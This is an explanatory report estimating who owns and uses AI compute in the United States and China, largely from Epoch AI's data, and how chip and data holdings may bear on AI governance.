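# Who Holds the Data and Computing Power for AI in the United States and China, and How That Shapes AI Governance

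## What AI companies need, and what counts as holding it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies need data and compute, the computing capacity used to train models on that data, to build their most capable models. A few companies in the United States and China hold most of the specialized chips and much of the data. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that produces many of the public estimates of chip holdings.

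AI governance means the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that direct how people develop and use AI. Many people claim that the companies with the most data and compute shape those rules. Judging that claim requires knowing what data and compute do, and what it means for a company to "have" them.

### What data and compute do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer runs text through the model, the model predicts what comes next, and the chips adjust the parameters slightly after each batch of text to reduce the errors. The text is split into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Running the finished model for users is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data as the raw material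 and computing power as the engine. It adds algorithms, the methods for using both, and the people who devise them.

Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, and inference takes two operations per parameter for each token that the model reads or writes. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

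6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Doubling a model's training text also doubles the computing bill for training it. Inference on the same model takes 140 billion FLOP per token, so it uses as much compute as training did once users have put 45 trillion tokens through the model, a total that a popular product reaches. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, including inference for services such as web search and translation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research (including training) in 2025.

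### Units, and one small fleet converted

FLOP measures work done. To measure the capacity to do that work, analysts convert a mix of different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a short format that developers now use widely. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips.

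Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, 1,000 H200s (a later Nvidia chip with the same 8-bit speed) and 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The fleet comes to 1,000 + 1,000 + 2,300 = 4,300 H100e, or 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at peak. Real fleets run well below their peak. At an assumed average of 40% of peak, this one would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about three weeks and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven months. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government above that amount.

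Companies often disclose the power capacity of their data centers instead of the number of chips in them. IT power is the part used by the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). That is roughly 1,360 watts per chip, although an H100 by itself draws at most 700. The gap is normal. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips. Dividing a company's total power by 700 watts therefore gives about twice as many chips as the company has.

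H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it can miss large differences between chips. The H100 and the H200 each count as one H100e, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 3.35 terabytes a second, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes, which it reads at 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A chip must read through the model's parameters for every new token it generates for a user. At one byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, so an H100 can read it about 48 times a second and an H200 about 69 times. The H200 also has 71 gigabytes left for users' ongoing conversations, compared with 10 on the H100. Nvidia puts the H200's advantage on one model of this size at up to 1.9 times, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*.

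The measure also leaves out networking. Eight of Nvidia's small L4 chips add up to almost one H100e (8 × 242 = 1,936 trillion operations a second), but a developer could not swap them for H100s in a large training run because they lack the fast direct link through which H100s exchange results. Differences in software are left out as well. GMI Cloud, which has a commercial interest because it rents out chips, estimates that the choice of software alone can make one H100 cluster produce twice as much as an identical one. The count also includes chips that are not yet in use, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and some then wait to be installed.

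Epoch AI has begun to correct for part of this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Most estimates still use H100e. It works well for comparing fleets of similar chips, but less well for comparing, say, Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, whose rated speeds may not match their real-world performance, as Epoch AI cautions.

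Nearly all the counts are estimates because chip companies seldom publish exact sales. Epoch AI gives most of its estimates with a 90% interval, a range it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. For chip sales, the top of that range is typically about twice the bottom.

### The companies

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI tracks its chips and those of AMD, Google (the TPU), Amazon (Trainium), and two Chinese companies, Huawei (Ascend) and Cambricon. Most designers outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan.

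The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centers. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent computers to other companies. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, specializes in renting out AI chips.

Frontier developers build the most capable general models. The five American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, a division of Google; Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Meta; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

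In China, the large companies tend to combine these roles. Alibaba (online shopping), Tencent (the messaging app WeChat), Baidu (web search) and ByteDance (TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin) all run data centers, rent out computing and train their own models. Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment, does all of this and also designs chips. DeepSeek is a much smaller company that grew out of a hedge fund and became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders know less about each Chinese company's share than about each American company's, because Epoch AI groups all mainland Chinese buyers together.

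### Owning, renting, using and cutting off

News reports often say that a company "has" a certain number of chips. That can mean any of four things, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

| Relation | What it means | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | The company bought the chips | Google and its TPUs | Chip sales, company accounts |
| Renting | The company pays for time on someone else's chips | OpenAI at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Contracts, stock market filings |
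| Using | The company trains or runs its own models on the chips | Google DeepMind on part of Google's fleet | Power disclosures, technical reports |
| Cutting off | A company or government can end another's use | SpaceX, by giving Anthropic notice | Contract terms, export law |

OpenAI and Anthropic use a great deal of compute but own very little of it. Google DeepMind uses one of the largest computing fleets in the world, but shares it with Google's other products and its cloud customers, so Google's total overstates what DeepMind can use. Google also rents compute from SpaceX. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries (remote access), which are not included in counts of what Chinese companies own.

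Use is the hardest of the four for outsiders to establish. In May 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, reviewed the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, their paper on the results, identifies Zhipu AI as the only notable developer whose own papers record training on Huawei chips. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek also trains on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical reports.

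Anthropic faces all these complications. It says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, with Amazon as its main provider. By May 2026 it had agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, another 5 from Google and the chip company Broadcom starting in 2027, and $30 billion of capacity at Microsoft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Partners with SpaceX to Expand AI Capacity*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its orders, as reported in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

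Suppliers' investments in Anthropic give them less control than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of its stock carries almost no voting rights, and the holders of that class are "primarily strategic business partners". Any leverage a supplier has over Anthropic comes mostly from the chips it provides.

A chip owner's leverage over an AI company depends on their contract, and the SpaceX deal is the best documented case. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, while SpaceX kept running its own models at a second site, Colossus 2. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the official announcement contained no such clause. A post on X is weak evidence that the condition is binding, but if it is, a chip owner has set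 a safety rule for a competitor through a supply contract, which would be a form of AI governance.

The ordinary terms are also in dispute. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk later called the deal a six-month lease, a term absent from the filing, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very tight, as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the deals had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with no notice possible before January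 2027.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel its compute agreement with Anthropic, then offer the same chips at two or three times the price, and that Anthropic would have almost no choice but to pay. His argument assumes that newly elected governors will slow the building of data centers. Musk answered that the cancellation clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would lose income if compute became plentiful and cheap. Both remarks appear in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An empty data center would also hurt SpaceX, which now makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The right to cut a customer off is worth most when the customer has nowhere else to go and the owner has another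 use for the chips. Anthropic has been working to have alternatives. Its software spreads work across several suppliers' chips, and it has begun leasing data centers of its own through partners.

Two companies cannot run the same chip at full load at the same time, but any number of them can train on the same text. Sastry and colleagues point out that this makes data much harder to withhold than hardware. Holding data therefore matters mainly when a company can keep others from getting it. Here, a data pool means a body of data that one organization can use for AI and can keep from others. Search histories and private messages count, but public web pages do not, because anyone with the means can copy them.

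### The claim in three parts

The claim that the biggest holders of data and compute shape the rules for AI combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

One question is who holds what, which we can answer by counting, but the result depends on whether we count owners or users. Google ranks near the top among owners and OpenAI is almost entirely absent, but both rank at the top among users.

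The holdings also have to be scarce, because a company gains little power from something its rivals and the government can easily get elsewhere. Compute appears to be scarce in 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But scarcity can end, as Musk allowed in his reply to Palihapitiya, and a shortage of chips does not imply a shortage of data.

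The last part, influence, is the hardest to establish. Large companies have money for lobbying, expert staff and popular products, any of which might sway a lawmaker without data or compute playing a role. Good evidence would include a particular rule, the company's position on it before the decision, a change toward that position, and a way the company's data or compute caused the change. For example, an owner might threaten to build elsewhere, or a regulator might depend on a company's computers for its own testing. The result may be regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Sastry and colleagues report that critics of a proposal to require a license for large-scale AI computing fear this outcome.

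Governance can also shape who holds computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, government limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Part of the gap between American and Chinese holdings therefore results from governance, so finding large holdings alongside favorable rules would not show which produced the other.

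## Counting who owns the AI chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so researchers estimate who owns the world's compute from sales figures, company accounts and data centers. The main public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, whose figures run to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, then converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e) and divides them among owners.

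### From sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's reported revenue, which was $102 billion for AI computing products in the year to January 2025. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price. It assumes an H100 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 on average in 2024.

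Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's total is roughly 7% below Nvidia's.

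Epoch AI uses different methods for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished products and reports its AI revenue to investors. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue comes from TPUs and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on analysts' figures for Huawei. It is least confident in its numbers for Amazon's Trainium, for which it has little analyst coverage.

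The conversion to H100e changes the picture a good deal. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of chip sales, Google received about 609,000 TPUs:

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 301,000 | 0.20 | 60,000 |
| TPU v5p | 134,000 | 0.46 | 62,000 |
| TPU v6e | 173,000 | 0.93 | 161,000 |
| All three | 609,000 | 0.46 | 283,000 |

Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter, which was 12% more chips than Google received but 2.4 times as much compute.

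Assigning the chips to owners is the last and hardest step. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, but Nvidia has many customers and does not publish what each one bought. It does tell investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Bloomberg analysts estimated that, as of January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Both sets of estimates rank Microsoft first, followed by Meta, Amazon and Google.

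Epoch AI had no comparable analyst figures for 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' spending. This raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% and left Microsoft's at 21%. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so Epoch AI used these adjusted shares to divide up most of the Nvidia compute in the database.

A smaller correction accounts for bulk discounts. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than other customers, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they make half of all purchases and pay 10% less, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

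(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 1.06

With a 5% discount the factor is 1.03.

Some owners disclose enough to make most of this estimation unnecessary. CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From the power each chip needs, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips in operation should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

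### Google and the other four

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The combined 4.9 million is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated world total of about 20 million.

The Nvidia part is easy to reproduce. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's compute, or roughly 12.5 million H100e. Epoch AI gives Google about 9% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025. With the discount factor, that comes to

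12.5 million × 0.09 × 1.05 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

The same calculation gives the approximate totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in the table below. The totals for Google and Meta come directly from Epoch AI.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center sales, 2025 | Other chips counted | Total H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9% | TPU | 4.9 million |
| Microsoft | 21% | AMD | about 3 million |
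| Amazon | 9% | Trainium, Inferentia | about 2.5 million |
| Meta | 13% | AMD | 2.3 million |
| Oracle | 7–8% | AMD | about 1 million |

Amazon's row is the least certain. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. At 0.67 H100e each, they add up to at least 1.3 million H100e. That would be slightly more than the total for Amazon's Nvidia chips, yet Epoch AI also says that Nvidia supplies most of Amazon's compute. One of the two totals must be off by at least about 100,000 H100e, and Amazon and Meta are too close to rank with confidence.

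Google's lead is more certain, because it would still own about 4.3 million H100e at the low end of the TPU range. Comparing two companies that buy mainly from Nvidia takes more care, because their intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company owns more. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If that estimate is too high, Microsoft's and Meta's totals are both too high, but Microsoft's 21% share is still larger than Meta's 13%.

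The five companies' joint share of the world's compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The series ends there because Epoch AI had not yet finalized its figures for the first quarter of 2026. Chinese companies together owned less compute than any one of the four largest companies.

Sales data cover a more recent period than ownership data, and the totals above are already well out of date. If the world's stock has kept growing at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Li measured, it rose from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by the middle of 2026 and will pass 50 million around the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in one recent quarter, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips and their total compute doubled.

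Some of those will belong to Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expected about 600,000 of them to arrive during 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic had rented nearly all its compute, and these deliveries would make it one of the larger owners.

### Checking against capital expenditure

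Every public company reports its capital expenditure, which is its spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. This figure gives a rough upper limit on how many chips the company could have bought.

Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion. If Meta accounted for 13% of Nvidia's data center revenue that year, which was around $200 billion, it paid Nvidia about $26 billion, or 36% of its capital expenditure. That is plausible for a company in the middle of an AI building program. At the 11% share that analysts had estimated for 2024, the fraction of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen slightly in 2025. That seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate. This check is therefore not fully independent, because Epoch AI used the spending figures to set the shares.

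Estimating chip ownership from spending also works much better for some companies than for others. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, while Oracle leases its buildings, so nearly all of Oracle's spending goes on equipment. Google pays far less for a given amount of compute than Nvidia's customers do. In late 2024, a TPU v6e cost Google about $4,100, or $4,400 per H100e, while an H100 cost around $25,000. The TPU price leaves out Google's own design costs, but the gap explains how Google can own more compute than Microsoft after spending less.

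Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital expenditures in 2025 and by April had planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). In July they raised their 2026 plans again, to between $735 billion and $750 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $175 billion to $190 billion and Meta $130 billion to $145 billion.

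Some of the increase goes to higher prices rather than more chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to more expensive memory and other components. The pace may also be hard to sustain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake the cash from their businesses in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

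One available comparison for Chinese companies is between single sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion, compared with $35.8 billion for SpaceX's Colossus 2 as of August. Epoch AI calculates both figures by multiplying the site's IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so they show how much larger Colossus 2 is, but not what Huawei paid for its chips.

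### Counting data centers from satellite images

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. They produce so much heat that most of their cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, and they have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as additional evidence because published lists of data centers vary in accuracy and completeness.

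Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit in an image, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans, and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building listed 144,480 gallons of cooling water a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

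About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of data center power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Errors can be large when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size.

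Colossus 2, in Memphis, is a good test because SpaceX published chip numbers in its stock market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* sets those numbers beside a series of images:

| Date | Visible on site | Chips, from the filing | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | none running | 0 | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines connected | 110,000 GB200 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
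| April 6, 2026 | First large array of fans finished | 110,000 GB300 added | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | at least 220,000 GB300 added | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The filing gave the number of chips, and the images showed when SpaceX could have switched them on. Estimates of IT power in June based on the chips, the cooling and the turbines were within about 11% of each other. The filing described the last group of chips as a planned expansion, so outsiders needed the images to tell whether SpaceX had finished it.

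On November 6, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037. A later count by Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 back in first place, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e. Epoch AI had forecast 1.4 million H100e for 2026 when it launched its database of sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). New Carlisle never led by H100e in November, even while it led by power, because its Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt.

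Overhead images can partly confirm the world total. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Those sites would hold between 13 and 14 million H100e at 864 H100e per megawatt, which is Epoch AI's ratio for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026. That is a rough minimum for the world, and it fits the sales data. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the compute in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, but it gets that percentage by comparing the sites with its own sales total, so the percentage can't be used to verify that total. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling fans visible from above.

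Images are also better evidence of a site's power than of the chips inside it. Unless a company discloses what it has installed, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time. On November 6, it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it had revised its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power changed by only 1%.

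### Where the count can go wrong

Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before the finished servers are shipped to a data center and installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The gap is this wide because sales grew so fast that the latest quarter made up a fifth of the total. CoreWeave's experience supports the shorter delay. It reported about three months between delivery and first income in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. With a one-quarter delay, about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running.

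Epoch AI's ownership data also exclude the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design, although Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own. Including these chips would raise the five hyperscalers' share. The data also omit chips from smaller designers, which makes the hyperscalers' share look larger than it is, because most of those chips belong to other owners.

Retired chips have only a small effect on the total. Epoch AI never subtracts chips it has already counted, although some of the oldest have surely been scrapped. Its sales table shows about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023. If owners had scrapped all of them, the world total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower.

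Ownership is sometimes unclear. SpaceX shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to SpaceX for simplicity. At Abilene, two investment and construction companies own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI assigns those chips to Oracle.

In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the same five companies held about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. In its later series, their share is 71%, up from 63%. The difference of about four percentage points between the two latest shares is about 800,000 of the 20 million H100e counted, close to everything Oracle owns, so small quarterly changes in the joint share deserve little weight. But both versions show a rise of similar size, and it would take a much larger error to overturn the main finding that the five companies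 hold most of the world's compute. They hold about 14.2 million H100e in the later count, and everyone else holds about 5.8 million. For the five companies' share to fall to half, Epoch AI would have to have missed another 8.4 million H100e elsewhere, almost one and a half times the 5.8 million it counted.

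## Estimating how much computing each US developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so data on chip ownership reveals little about how much compute each developer can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute available to five American developers at the end of 2025. It counts the chips each developer has available for research, training and inference, including any that are temporarily idle.

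None of the five developers publishes a full list of its chips, so the method depends on what each one discloses. If a developer's power capacity is known, Epoch AI converts it into a number of chips. If the best evidence is a cloud bill, Epoch AI divides the bill by the hourly price of renting a chip. A lab inside a larger company shares data centers with the rest of the company and may pay no cloud bill, so Epoch AI instead multiplies the parent company's number of chips by the share it thinks the lab receives.

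### OpenAI, by power and by spending

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Turning power into compute requires knowing the mix of chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips in roughly the proportions that Nvidia sold them, with a short delay for installation. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much arithmetic. One megawatt therefore supports

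H100: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100e

GB200: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e

OpenAI's fleet also included some older chips, and its average works out to about 892 H100e per megawatt. The model raises the disclosed 1,900 megawatts slightly, to 1,950, because OpenAI's figure seems a little more likely to be too low than too high:

1,950 × 892 ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Much of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power. If OpenAI was also counting cooling and other overhead, it had a little over 1 million H100e.

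OpenAI's cloud bill helps to settle this. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a rental price would give the average fleet during the year, which was much smaller than the fleet in December. The calculation needs the rate of spending at the end of the year instead. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by then. At $1.70 per H100e for each hour, that pays for

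$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

This matches Epoch AI's median spending-based estimate, which has an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. A price of $1.70 is also close to the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year contracts in August 2025. A fleet of just over 1 million H100e would mean OpenAI was paying around $2.70, which is hard to believe for such a large customer. The spending and power estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100e respectively. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because it requires fewer assumptions.

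Both estimates probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to about 25%. OpenAI benefits less from those chips, since it cannot move them to research.

### Anthropic, by a rival's estimate of its power

For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. In April 2026 it sent investors a letter presenting compute as its advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Epoch AI therefore allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, account for 52% of the power,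 and that Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977, account for the rest:

1,377 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The guess about Trainium makes little difference. Raising its share from 20% to 80% lowers the result only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a smaller fleet than OpenAI's memo implies. The bill was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo implies that Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid, Anthropic's spending rate at the end of the year would have covered about 720,000 H100e. To have 1.19 million, it must have paid only about $1.03. Part of that price gap is plausible because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

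A surge in spending late in the year could also explain some of it, but probably not much. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and Forlini reported $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, which would still have paid for only about 890,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour each.

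Data centers provide another check. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably the only large user. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. The likely bias in the estimate for OpenAI suggests that Anthropic's true total is above 1.19 million H100e, but the cloud bill suggests a lower figure. The 90% interval, 842,000 to 1.72 million, includes both possibilities.

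### Labs inside larger companies

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. In its model of chip users, Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running, somewhat fewer than the 4 million in its earlier work. The next step is to estimate how many of the 3.42 million served Google DeepMind's research and models.

Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google's cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

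0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 1.58 million for DeepMind, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. DeepMind's overall share of Google's running chips could be from 32% to 67%. If the number of running chips is fixed at 3.42 million, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.3 million because of uncertainty about the share. If the share is fixed at 46%, the estimate ranges only from 1.2 to 2.1 million because of uncertainty about how many chips Google had running. More accurate chip sales data would therefore not remove most of the uncertainty about DeepMind.

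Evidence about DeepMind's share of Google's computing power is thin and sometimes conflicting. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so DeepMind may have had about as much computing power for research as OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's computing power. If the cloud business used another 50%, only 10% was left for advertising, search, maps and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little.

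Meta poses the same problem. It had about 1.72 million H100e running, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used a little over half of that, plus a small amount of rented compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of that share, 33% to 80%, "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure for the year would support its core business, but it then began hiring heavily for frontier AI and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

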